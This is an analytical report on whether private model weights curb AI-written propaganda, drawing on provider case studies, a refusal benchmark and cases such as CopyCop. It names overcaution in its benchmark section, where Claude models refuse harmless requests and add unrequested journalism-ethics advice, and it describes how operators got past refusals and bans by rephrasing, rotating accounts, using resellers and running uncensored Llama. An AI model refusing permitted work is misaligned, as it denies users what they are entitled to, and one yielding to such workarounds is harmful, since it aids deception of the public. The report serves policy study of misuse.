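Narayanan and Kapoor gave the best-known argument about propaganda in *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, published in March 2023. They were answering experts who expected the LLaMA leak to cause an explosion of scams and disinformation. They also had in mind the report by Goldstein and colleagues, which they recommended as an overview of "*hypothetical* malicious uses" (their emphasis). They expected the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus to have important counterarguments. A typical forecast, which NTIA later quoted, was that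 generative models would "improve the content, reduce the cost, and increase the scale of campaigns" and attract political actors who had not run such campaigns before.

The philosopher Seth Lazar suggested that the cost of producing lies doesn't limit influence operations, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed. A liar can write a false story in minutes, but getting strangers to see it, believe it and pass it on is much harder, and a language model doesn't supply an audience. If they are right, cheaper text saves propagandists a little money and changes little else, whether the weights are private or public.

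Their evidence was the lack of documented malicious use of earlier open-weight models. They doubted that such use had gone unnoticed, because people had noticed plenty of misuse by those who only wanted to save time or make money. Students had cheated on homework, machine-written stories had overrun a science fiction magazine, and the news site CNET had published investment advice full of errors. Matt Salganik, a colleague, asked whether this comparison was fair, because malicious users try harder to hide. He pointed out that wildlife biologists give extra weight to species that are hard to spot. They answered that software could recognise machine-written text fairly well in bulk, though not in single cases, and that evading detection might cost more than writing by hand.

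Narayanan and Kapoor extended their argument about propaganda to spam, less successfully. Cormac Herley had proposed in a paper that Nigerian scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, better writing wouldn't help a scammer. But Jenna Burrell, who had spent years studying scammers on the ground, objected that they mention Nigeria because they cannot easily collect money from anywhere else, and that their stories had become more plausible over time. Narayanan and Kapoor added a note calling this a compelling reason not to rely on Herley. The propaganda argument doesn't depend on Herley's theory, so Burrell's objection doesn't affect it, but it shouldn't be extended to fraud.

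There were no documented cases at first, but by July 2024 NTIA reported evidence that people were using open models to create disinformation. This weakens the bottleneck argument but doesn't refute it, since a propagandist can use a model every day and still have no readers. Solaiman and colleagues likewise argue that distribution limits the impact of machine-written disinformation, though they allow that an election could change the level of concern.

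One decent reply to the bottleneck argument is that volume might itself solve the problem of distribution, by overwhelming the people who moderate platforms. NTIA treated this as the key question and noted that some researchers were sceptical. Another is that writing is easy for an organisation with paid staff, but a single person who wants to run fifty accounts in a foreign language lacks the labour, which a model supplies. The bottleneck argument is therefore weakest for low-resource actors, although they also have the fewest means of finding an audience.

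The remaining reply comes from Narayanan and Kapoor themselves, who thought that the biggest threat from language models, for both disinformation and fraud, was probably personalised conversation, which can persuade far better than a single message sent to everyone. A model that can chat with thousands of people at once also handles part of the distribution. They called the question of whether developers should publish weights too complex for the essay, but they warned against arguments for secrecy that rest on misuse nobody has documented, and asked companies that host models to publish audits of how people abuse them.

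### Where the two positions part

Much of this disagreement is about facts that somebody could check. Five questions matter most.

1. **What does hosted access allow?** If providers refuse most propaganda requests or soon notice the customers behind them, downloadable weights offer a propagandist something new. If a closed model writes the posts and nobody notices, they offer much less.
2. **Where do blocked actors go?** Supporters of withholding need a ban to stop people, or at least to slow them down. Sceptics expect displacement to another account, another provider or a downloaded model.
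3. **What does a substitute cost, in money and in skill?** The answer has to cover an amateur as well as a programmer, and a small model that is good enough for the job as well as the best one available.
4. **Can anyone detect where a text came from?** The lack of known cases in early 2023 was reassuring only if people could recognise machine-written propaganda when they met it. A platform that can recognise it also has a defence that works whether or not the weights are private.
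5. **Does volume matter?** If a hundred times as many posts bring much more influence, cheap text is dangerous and it is worth arguing over who supplies it. If they bring hardly any, private weights can't prevent much harm from mass-produced posts, because there is little to prevent.

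## What propagandists have done with hosted models

Researchers tried out a hosted model as a propaganda tool before many propagandists could get hold of one. Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues (2021), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had free access to GPT-3 while OpenAI was still choosing its customers. CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* describes how the model did at six tasks that are common in disinformation campaigns:

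- Writing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial. GPT-3 excelled at this with little human help.
- Turning a headline into a medium-length story that fits a given worldview. It did well, and fine-tuning made the results consistent.
- Rewriting a news article from a new political angle. It did reasonably well in a small trial.
- Inventing conspiracy stories. It easily copied the style of QAnon, though nobody knew how followers would react.
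- Writing messages that set racial or religious groups against one another. A person working with GPT-3 could produce credible ones in minutes, and the model readily supplied stereotypes and racist language.
- Changing people's minds. After survey respondents read five short messages about sanctions on China, the share who opposed the sanctions doubled.

A human wrote the prompts and, for the harder tasks, picked and edited the results. The survey respondents saw only messages that a person had selected, so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-3's raw output would have affected them. Buchanan and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 would not replace everyone in a disinformation campaign but would let the staff write far more. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quoted their judgement that no existing system could take over all the work of Russia's Internet Research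 Agency. The researchers called their results a low-end estimate, because real propagandists would have fewer scruples and might have more resources.

### Two lone operators and an advertising agency

By 2026, people with few resources were doing similar work on hosted models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude. Anthropic disrupted them between December 2025 and August 2026.

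One person in Gaibandha, a district of Bangladesh, automated the production of false news in Bengali. A program called "fake_news_3.py" sent requests to Claude through the API and each time received 15 headlines, 3 detailed false stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Other software turned the material into audio and video, and a second script scheduled the videos on YouTube at least a month ahead. The stories favoured the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents. The operator aimed them at rural supporters with limited literacy and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for any of it.

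The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to evade limits and detection, and produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. Money is very unlikely to have been an obstacle, since even at 10,000 tokens a batch, the output would have cost about $30 at the highest API price that Solaiman and colleagues found in early 2025. Anthropic put the operation in Category Three of the Breakout Scale because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms. But Anthropic found no sign that the videos spread beyond those channels, which seems closer to Nimmo's definition of Category Two.

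A single operator in Kenya, with an even simpler setup, asked Claude for batches of 50 tweets that would look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The operator supplied the topics, talking points and hashtags, and often the draft tweets as well, so Claude mostly produced more tweets and made them sound natural. The operator used the same template to advertise shops, with a link in every fifth post. Anthropic rated this operation Category One.

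Anthropic traced the third operation, a network of about 70 fake local news sites, to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the stories. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The agency's prompts specified each article's format, length and number of links to other pages on the site. Claude invented some articles and rewrote others from the work of real journalists, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different readers. The network's politics also varied, apparently depending on who was paying.

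Anthropic says that it disrupted the French network early, before the sites could build a real audience, but the agency had already been publishing for more than two months. The sites posted near-identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers only operations that it stopped from December onwards.

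GPT-3 could already do most of this in 2021. The Kenyan tweets match the first of CSET's six tasks, the Bangladeshi stories the second and the French rewrites the third. The main change is that the work now needs little human effort. CSET's researchers selected and edited GPT-3's output, whereas the Bangladeshi program ran with minimal supervision and sent its output straight to video.

Anthropic describes no fine-tuning in any of the nine cases. CSET had needed fine-tuning to get consistent stories, but operators now get consistency by giving the model the same written instructions every time. One operator, whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, used a master file to give Claude the same mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood across hundreds of sessions. An API or even a chat page was enough to produce political text in bulk, without access to the model's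 weights.

### The same work with state backing

A Russian state operation in the Central African Republic used Claude for similar work. A Russian-speaking operator in the capital, Bangui, gave the model topics and pro-Russian and anti-French talking points. Claude turned these into scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created in 2017. The operation also used Claude to draft staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and to advise on which employees to dismiss.

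Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, a network that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service is thought to have controlled since late 2023. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026), an investigation into Russian influence in Africa, describes two invoices for ChatGPT and Claude tied to a leading Politology figure in the country. Russian intelligence apparently had no special access and was using the same commercial products as everyone else.

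The operation had a radio transmitter, a paid staff and friendly local news outlets. Anthropic rated it Category Four, above all three small operations. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that distribution is the bottleneck, although a single case is weak evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor were more worried about personalised conversation, and one of the nine cases comes close to it. Anthropic linked the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition movement in exile. Its operators had an AI agent running on Claude read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to copy the activist's style. The agent then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that AI was involved. The fake accounts also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. The operation was far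 smaller than one that chats with thousands of voters, but it shows that a hosted model can hold this kind of conversation.

### ChatGPT for posts, pitches and paperwork

OpenAI published three reports on influence operations between June and October 2026. They describe organised groups, most of which used ChatGPT for a small part of a larger operation. The accounts came from China, Russia and Iran. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China or Russia, so operators there used VPNs, which hide a user's location, as did the Iranian operators.

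OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. The operators in the first group appeared to work for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans and had ChatGPT write comments complaining that data centres were raising household electricity bills. The second group produced comments and cartoons criticising American tariffs. Both groups used ChatGPT to edit their work reports, and the first also asked it for code to automate logins on several social media platforms. OpenAI rated the activity Category One.

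OpenAI's August report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), says that accounts in Russia used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the website of the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. None of the site's articles came from OpenAI's models. OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name.

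The institute issued a statement disputing press coverage of the findings. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, points out that the statement did not address UNICEF's denial of the partnership claimed on the institute's website.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, describes a Russian operation. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In those reports, they claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. News of one event reached Poland, where a member of the European Parliament responded to it.

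OpenAI rated this Russian operation Category Five, the highest rating it had given, although the operators had used ChatGPT mainly for paperwork. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the model also wrote some of the propaganda, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. People did much of the rest of the work. The operators controlled a sham research centre whose employees in Latin America apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) counts more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research.

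The Iranian operators in the October report got more out of the model's writing. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to draft emails pitching them to editors. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets ran nearly 100 of the articles. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. This is good evidence that writing can be the hard part for people working in a foreign language, and that a model removes much of the difficulty.

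The same operators also produced batches of social media comments. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments only Category Two, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Low-resource actors could copy the method, since pitching an article to a small website requires no money or network of fake accounts. OpenAI could not identify the operators but thought they looked like a commercial firm working for a client.

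### What the models refused

In these operations the models mostly refused requests that threatened or defamed particular people. Claude refused to name real people as militants for the radio operation in Bangui, whose operator wanted the security forces to act against them. The operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. A Turkish company was using Claude to build an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, with about a thousand fake accounts. Claude identified one of the company's documents as material for political defamation and refused the request, but the company negotiated milder wording and continued.

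ChatGPT was less consistent. It refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying for the first of the two groups in OpenAI's June report, but for the second group it wrote comments that harassed dissidents and repeated antisemitic claims. When the second group asked it to design a system for monitoring online opinion, ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but nothing on how to collect it.

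Anthropic mentions no refusals in the Bangladeshi, Kenyan or French cases. This is easy to understand for the Kenyan tweets, since praising a minister is legitimate and the only deception was pretending that the tweets were spontaneous. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) calls this kind of request a "gray zone" and lists translating text, changing code and building a website as examples. The Bangladeshi case is harder to excuse, because the operator repeatedly asked for invented news and got it.

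Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) measured refusals more systematically in *InfoOps Bench*. They work at Pattrn.ai, which monitors about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. Software extracts claims that would do serious harm if many people believed them, drops any that a fact-check confirms, and samples 50 each week. The July 2026 edition tested 17 models from 8 providers.

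Quelle and colleagues gave each model every claim in four different prompts. The simplest asked for a social media post, while the most manipulative told the model to act as a news influencer or an advocacy campaigner. No prompt mentioned disinformation or the claim's source. Another language model then judged the replies, and it agreed with human judges 92.3% of the time. A reply counted as compliance if it repeated the claim at full strength or made it worse, for example by inventing sources. To check whether a model was just avoiding politics, they also tested 50 harmless facts, such as France's hosting of the 2024 Olympics, and 50 well-founded criticisms of China.

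| Models tested | Complied with propaganda claims (%) | Made the claim worse (%) | Complied with harmless claims (%) | Complied with criticism of China (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 | 9.0–13.2 | 0.0–1.1 | 70–72 | 55–83 |
| Moonshot: Kimi K3 | 25.3 | 0.7 | 88 | 24 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol, Luna, Terra | 44.5–53.6 | 0.0–0.2 | 95–97 | 77–82 |
| DeepSeek: V4 Pro, V4 Flash | 61.7–66.6 | 4.2–17.3 | 96 | 18–41 |
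| Google: Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash Lite | 63.8–65.7 | 1.5–2.1 | 98–100 | 90–95 |
| Meta: Llama 4 Maverick | 66.5 | 15.8 | 91 | 86 |
| Z.ai: GLM 5.2 | 75.6 | 6.1 | 99 | 92 |
| Google: Gemma 4 31B | 78.3 | 9.5 | 97 | 97 |
| Mistral: Ministral 3B, 8B, 14B | 87.9–90.7 | 62.2–66.5 | 95–97 | 94–98 |

How often a model complied depended most on which company had made it. Private weights do not explain the differences, since Kimi K3, an open-weight model, complied less often than any of OpenAI's closed models, and Google's closed Gemini models complied about as often as Meta's open-weight Llama. Size does not explain them either, since Mistral's smallest and largest models behaved almost alike. However, anyone with Kimi K3's weights can still train it to stop refusing.

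Across the models, the plain request produced more compliance than any of the disguised ones, so an amateur who knows no tricks is at no disadvantage here.

Quelle and colleagues found that some of the safest models also refuse harmless requests or water down their answers. The three Claude models complied least with propaganda requests and also least with harmless ones. Haiku 4.5 scored lower partly because it added unrequested advice about journalistic ethics. But the link depends almost entirely on Claude and, to a lesser degree, Kimi K3. All the other models complied with at least 91% of the harmless requests, however much propaganda they wrote. GPT-5.4 Mini, an older OpenAI model included for comparison, complied with 34% of the propaganda requests and 96% of the harmless ones. A provider can apparently reduce compliance with propaganda a good deal without making a model less helpful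 with harmless requests, though none in this test got it near 10% without that effect.

Some of the refusals from Moonshot's and DeepSeek's models look like censorship that protects the Chinese government rather than the victims of propaganda. Kimi K3's compliance fell from 88% on harmless claims to 24% on criticism of China, and Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of 200 such prompts.

Anthropic's models did best in this benchmark, yet they also wrote thousands of articles for the French agency. One reason is that the benchmark uses only claims that would do serious harm, whereas the agency often wanted an ordinary news story rewritten with a slant. Another is that software can discard refusals, so even at 9% compliance, a thousand requests yield about 90 usable posts. They also leave some 900 failures that the provider could notice, but the benchmark doesn't test whether it would. The benchmark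 also uses only English, whereas the Bangladeshi operator worked in Bengali, and Quelle and colleagues expect models to comply more often in languages other than English.

### How providers found the operations

The company that hosts a model can see people planning an influence operation, while a social media platform usually sees the operation only once its posts are circulating. Anthropic credits its own detection systems or investigations with uncovering seven of the nine cases. Operators often gave themselves away. Iranian propagandists registered accounts with foreign phone numbers but then repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their roles were. The Russians in OpenAI's October report used ChatGPT to write up their secret work for their bosses. Linvill told NPR that they wanted a shortcut, "but in this case it helped get them caught".

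A few suspicious posts can also lead investigators to a much larger operation. OpenAI began its August investigation with AI-generated social media posts, then found the institute's copied articles and a country "sovereignty" index that flattered Russia.

The other two of Anthropic's nine cases came from outside tips. All Eyes on Wagner alerted it to the radio operation, and OpenAI told it about the Kenyan operator, whom OpenAI had already caught. OpenAI has relied on outsiders too. *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) describes Russian accounts that OpenAI began investigating after reading a threat report from Meta. The radio case is the more worrying of Anthropic's two. The operator was producing material for daily broadcast and had asked Claude to help put real people in danger, yet Anthropic's review began with a tip from journalists and researchers who had been following the network for their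 own reasons. Investigators are unlikely to be following an amateur with no such history.

### The cases nobody reports

Nearly all this evidence comes from companies describing misuse that they caught on their own services. Anthropic says that its cases are not typical and that it chose the most notable and novel. Bot Mutiny gives OpenAI's total as 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, or about one a month. These disclosures don't indicate how many operations the companies missed.

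The missing cases probably differ from the published ones. Someone who asks a chat page for twenty political posts a week gives the provider few signs of misuse, and a provider that did notice would have little reason to write a case study about it. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent states and firms relative to individuals. They also overrepresent careless people, who are easier to catch. Only two of the nine operations Anthropic reported were run by a lone operator with no known state backing, but that count is almost no evidence of how common such people are.

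It is harder to judge whether the reported cases overstate or understate how successful the operations are. Providers stop some operations before they find an audience, which makes hosted models look less useful to propagandists than they might be. But a company that picks notable cases to report will favour those that went furthest.

Providers also have an interest in publishing these cases, since each one suggests that monitoring works, which is a selling point for closed models. Still, both companies published details that embarrass them, such as the 300 false stories Claude wrote for rural Bangladesh, and outsiders have confirmed some of the findings. NPR cites an NBC News count of at least 21 articles by four of the fake Iranian authors in Middle East Monitor, and a Peruvian newspaper reported that one of the school events took place.

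These reports cannot show whether propagandists prefer hosted models to downloaded ones, because no provider logs the prompts of someone who runs a model on their own machine. The two Chinese groups in OpenAI's June report used ChatGPT to attack American AI. China's strategy for what it calls "cyber special operations" emphasises running Chinese open-weight models on local machines, where no provider can observe and report their use. OpenAI could not say why the two groups had used ChatGPT instead.

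## What happens after a refusal or a ban

After a provider refuses a request or closes an account, the user may give up, switch to worse tools, or continue much as before with another account or model. Keeping weights private prevents little misuse unless the first two outcomes are common. A fair test would compare how much an operation published and how many people it reached before and after the block, ideally alongside a similar unblocked operation. Providers can rarely make this comparison because they lose sight of an operator once they close the account.

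The easiest response to a refusal is to rephrase the request, as the radio operator in Bangui and the Turkish company did. Rephrasing also worked for one of several Chinese users whom Anthropic linked to local security services. Claude refused to write the user's weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for what the police call "control".

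### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help discrediting Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who became prime minister soon afterwards. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a six-part plan that included sending politicians complaints from fake foreign residents. ChatGPT refused to advise on it. At the end of October, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered five of the six parts, omitting only the one about conditions in Inner Mongolia.

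The refusal delayed the campaign by two weeks at most, and perhaps not at all, since any campaign takes time to launch. The account also stayed open, so the user could return to ChatGPT with the paperwork.

Hardly anyone saw the campaign's posts. OpenAI found its hashtag, which means roughly "right-wing symbiont", in small numbers on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, an illustration-sharing site. By late November, no video on a YouTube channel that used the hashtag had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. The refusal probably doesn't explain this, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, and the unit's other work did little better. In one update, the user counted more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 had over 300 shares or comments.

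The campaign's first hashtag was in slightly awkward Japanese, and a more idiomatic version replaced it in November. This is the one small hint that the campaign was worse off without ChatGPT's help. ChatGPT might have written the idiomatic version the first time, but a Japanese speaker might have done so too.

The operators may have turned to Chinese open-weight models, but the evidence is thin. The user's reports described heavy use of AI models on local machines, and one claimed that teams in the province had experimented with two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this, and nothing ties either model to the Takaichi campaign. An account that posted the campaign's memes labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, but they didn't appear to come from OpenAI's models. The user also claimed that 300 people in the province worked on influence operations,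 and a staff that size can write a plan and a few hundred posts without AI. The case is good evidence that a refusal doesn't stop a police force, though a person working alone, with no colleagues to take over the writing, might have been unable to continue.

### CopyCop

The best-documented case of an actor changing models is CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites. Its main operator is very likely John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow. Early in 2024 the network was using commercial models, as its earlier site DCWeekly had. In October 2024 the Washington Post reported that the operators were running a model on their own servers. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) adds evidence of this and identifies the model as probably one of two "uncensored" versions of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, that were altered so that they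 rarely refuse. Both versions have 8 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer.

Nobody outside the network has inspected its servers, so Recorded Future, a security company, had to piece the story together:

- An article from February 2025, on a site posing as an American newspaper, contained a stray message from the model. The message gave January 2023 as the limit of the model's knowledge, which is close to the limit for Llama.
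- A web address with ties to Dougan briefly showed the login page of a program for chatting with self-hosted models.
- Dougan told French television that the network did not rely on commercial APIs, and the broadcast showed a script that started up a locally run model.
- At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an uncensored Llama and described asking TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to fine-tune models on.

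Dougan may have been boasting, but the login page and the stray message don't depend on anything Dougan said.

The network grew after the change. Its operators set up more than 300 websites in the first nine months of 2025, most of them posing as local media in the United States, France, Canada and Germany. They also began publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. A small downloaded model was evidently good enough to supply the text for all this.

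CopyCop's uncensored models also made mistakes. One site ran an invented story about leaked NATO intelligence that ended with the model's comment that "the tone is objective and factual". In other articles, the model failed to return its text as JSON, a format that lets software read each part of an article automatically, and the output included questions to the operators about what they wanted. Recorded Future thinks that removing a model's refusals can damage its ability to follow instructions, and that the uncensored models probably make such mistakes harder to avoid. This is plausible, but CopyCop's articles had contained stray messages before the switch to uncensored models. Without a count of errors from both periods, it isn't clear how many of the mistakes the switch caused.

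The mistakes may not have mattered much, because Llama was used to rewrite real news stories so that the sites looked like working newspapers. The material meant to do damage consisted of deepfake videos, forged documents and interviews with fake whistleblowers. Dougan and a Moscow organisation called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise prepared it, and friendly influencers then spread it. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, 29 had so far carried only rewritten news. Recorded Future found that the targeted stories regularly drew a lot of genuine engagement, but that is weak evidence of how well Llama wrote the filler around them.

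CopyCop is also an imperfect test of a ban, because Recorded Future doesn't report that any provider had banned the network. Dougan complained about bias, saying there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news". If commercial models kept softening the propaganda, their training worked as a mild form of refusal and may have helped to drive the network away. Or the operators may have wanted to work where no provider could watch them. Either way, the providers could no longer see the network's prompts, which they have used to catch many other operations.

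CopyCop is also not a low-resource actor. The Washington Post and the US Treasury reported that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, helped pay for the servers. However, the model was the cheapest part of the operation. Uncensored versions of Llama are free, and a person with a decent computer and some patience could use one to fill a handful of fake news sites. The GRU's support presumably mattered more for running hundreds of sites and producing the videos.

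Meta clearly helped CopyCop by publishing Llama, though the network could have used another company's open-weight model if Meta had kept Llama private. Hanhijärvi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, a paper for a European research centre on hybrid threats, found that groups linked to Russia use whatever AI tools are on the open market and cannot afford to develop many of their own. Chinese groups have strong domestic models. Bans by American companies would therefore probably hurt Russian propagandists more than Chinese ones if the open market consisted only of hosted models, but it also includes open-weight models, which people can still run after a ban. Low-resource actors are in the same position as the Russian groups, since they too depend entirely on what other people make available.

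### Operations that came back

Other banned operators opened new accounts with the company that had banned them. OpenAI has caught at least two influence operations that returned, and in both cases the later activity looked different.

Stop News, a Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in 2024, ran websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain. A marketing company appeared to run it, and also used ChatGPT to write advertisements for unlicensed gambling. By 2025 the operation was using ChatGPT again to write for the same fake outlets. It had generated an unusual number of images the first time, but now it produced mostly text, including scripts for short news videos. In the most elaborate cases, the operators split a script into two-sentence snippets and had ChatGPT write a prompt for each, apparently for another company's video generator.

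OpenAI rated Stop News Category Three on the Breakout Scale in 2024 and Category Two a year later. The lower rating corrects a mistake, so it isn't evidence that the ban reduced the operation's reach. Stop News had probably never reached Category Three. OpenAI had counted the operation's apparent partnerships with British websites, which researchers, including the French government agency VIGINUM, later showed were probably fictitious. The operators had exploited flaws in those sites to add material without the owners' knowledge.

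VIGINUM dated the drop in images to when OpenAI and Meta published reports on the operation. The ban may have caused the drop, or the operators may have cut back because they realised that investigators could now recognise their style. The new videos found some viewers. A YouTube channel with an AI-generated newsreader had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, although OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had shared them. The operation's main account on X had 172 followers.

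The other operation, known as STORM-2035, probably came from Iran. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes long articles on five websites, along with comments from more than a dozen fake people on X and one on Instagram. OpenAI banned the accounts behind them in August 2024. The following February, OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) reported five more banned accounts, whose tweets and articles had appeared on websites and social media accounts run by this operation and another Iranian one. By June, according to OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025), the operators had returned but were producing only short comments for X, usually a dozen at a time. A typical tweet had between 150 and 350 views and no likes, and OpenAI rated the activity Category One.

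This looks more like a ban that weakened an operation. The articles and Instagram posts had gone, at least from the accounts OpenAI could see, but OpenAI also noticed that the operators were taking more care to keep different parts of their work separate. They may have stopped writing articles, or they may have been using other accounts or another company's model to write them. A provider cannot easily tell which has happened when it sees less activity after a ban.

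The Kenyan operator who generated tweets in batches of 50 is the closest case to a low-resource actor. OpenAI's tip to Anthropic concerned "recidivist activity", meaning that the operator had already returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban. Anthropic then found the same kind of work on Claude, but gives no dates that would show whether the operator moved there because of the ban or had been using both models all along. The tip is encouraging, since changing providers helps a banned operator much less if the providers share information.

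OpenAI noted in October 2025 that more and more of the actors it banned appeared to combine models from different companies. A ban removes only one of the tools such actors use, so they can continue without having to find or learn anything new.

Some banned groups probably return without being recognised. One X account in OpenAI's June 2026 report posted a cartoon of President Trump made with ChatGPT. It also shared images of the Philippine president from a Chinese operation exposed the previous October. OpenAI thought this was too little evidence to prove a connection. If the same group ran both operations, it had come back after a ban and OpenAI had counted it as a new one.

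### New accounts and resold access

A ban applies to an account, and a person can open another. The Bangladeshi operator had 29 accounts with Anthropic. After banning them, Anthropic wrote that it expected the operator to try again, and it built software to recognise the same pattern of activity. A ban also does not remove material the model has already written. The Bangladeshi videos already scheduled on YouTube could still appear unless YouTube removed them. Anthropic sent its evidence to the platforms.

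People can also buy access from a reseller, who holds the accounts and passes on customers' requests. The provider may then see only the reseller, and banning the reseller cuts off its honest customers too. Some resellers use stolen credentials, so the activity appears under the name of a legitimate customer who knows nothing about it.

Large resellers recover quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that served scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude, and worked with partners to take down the network behind it. The platform's operator had access again within days. The developer then programmed the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went to another company's more permissive model. With such a system, a refusal causes no delay, and the customer may never learn of it. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba had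 been using to collect training data, Alibaba recovered quickly too, by shifting its traffic to a second pool of accounts.

An individual with no money can't keep thousands of spare accounts but can become a reseller's customer, which is risky. Anthropic describes a group that advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model, and stole the customers' account details. Even where bans don't prevent access, they therefore make it less reliable and more dangerous for amateurs. Providers can also ask for proof of identity, as Anthropic does when it detects signs of abuse. This is probably a bigger obstacle for one person than for a company that buys false identities in bulk.

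### Actors who gave up

The clearest report of a blocked actor giving up on a model comes from 2026 and concerns a company rather than an amateur. Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills by training its own model on Fable's answers. Fable has stronger safeguards against hacking requests than other Claude models, and they spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's employees eventually abandoned Fable and continued the effort with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

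Being pushed onto a weaker model can be a serious setback. Anthropic describes a researcher who used Claude to plan risky experiments on bird flu. Because of safeguards on the stronger models, all of the work took place on Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic estimates gave mostly clerical help. CopyCop filled hundreds of websites using a small Llama model, which suggests that propagandists lose much less by using a weaker model.

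None of the influence operations described here is known to have ended because of a refusal or a ban. But a person who asks for fake news stories, is refused twice and loses interest leaves almost nothing to investigate. Quitting is hardest to observe among amateurs, who are the most likely to quit.

Providers could use their own records to count how many users rephrase a refused request, how many never return to the subject, and how many banned customers reappear. OpenAI's and Anthropic's case reports contain no such figures, and they contain little about lone operators beyond the Kenyan and Bangladeshi cases.

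## What it costs to train or run a substitute

A person who loses access to a closed model can train another, download one, or pay a company to run one. In 2020 no model like GPT-3 was available to download, so an outsider who wanted one had to train it. Seger and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing alone cost at least $4.6 million, far more than an individual could pay. Training is still expensive, but companies now give strong models away, so an amateur can pay only to adapt and run one.

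### The arithmetic of training

A simple rule gives the amount of computing that a training run needs:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. To predict one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. The training software then calculates how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about four more operations per parameter. Many of the largest models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the rule counts only the ones in use.

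Llama 3 8B, the model that CopyCop probably used in an altered form, has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. The rule gives its cost in three steps:

1. 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion is 7.2 × 10²³ operations.
2. A GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computing, can manage about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a well-run training job. One GPU would therefore need 1.8 billion seconds, or 500,000 hours. A thousand of them would need three weeks.
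3. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the run costs about $1 million.

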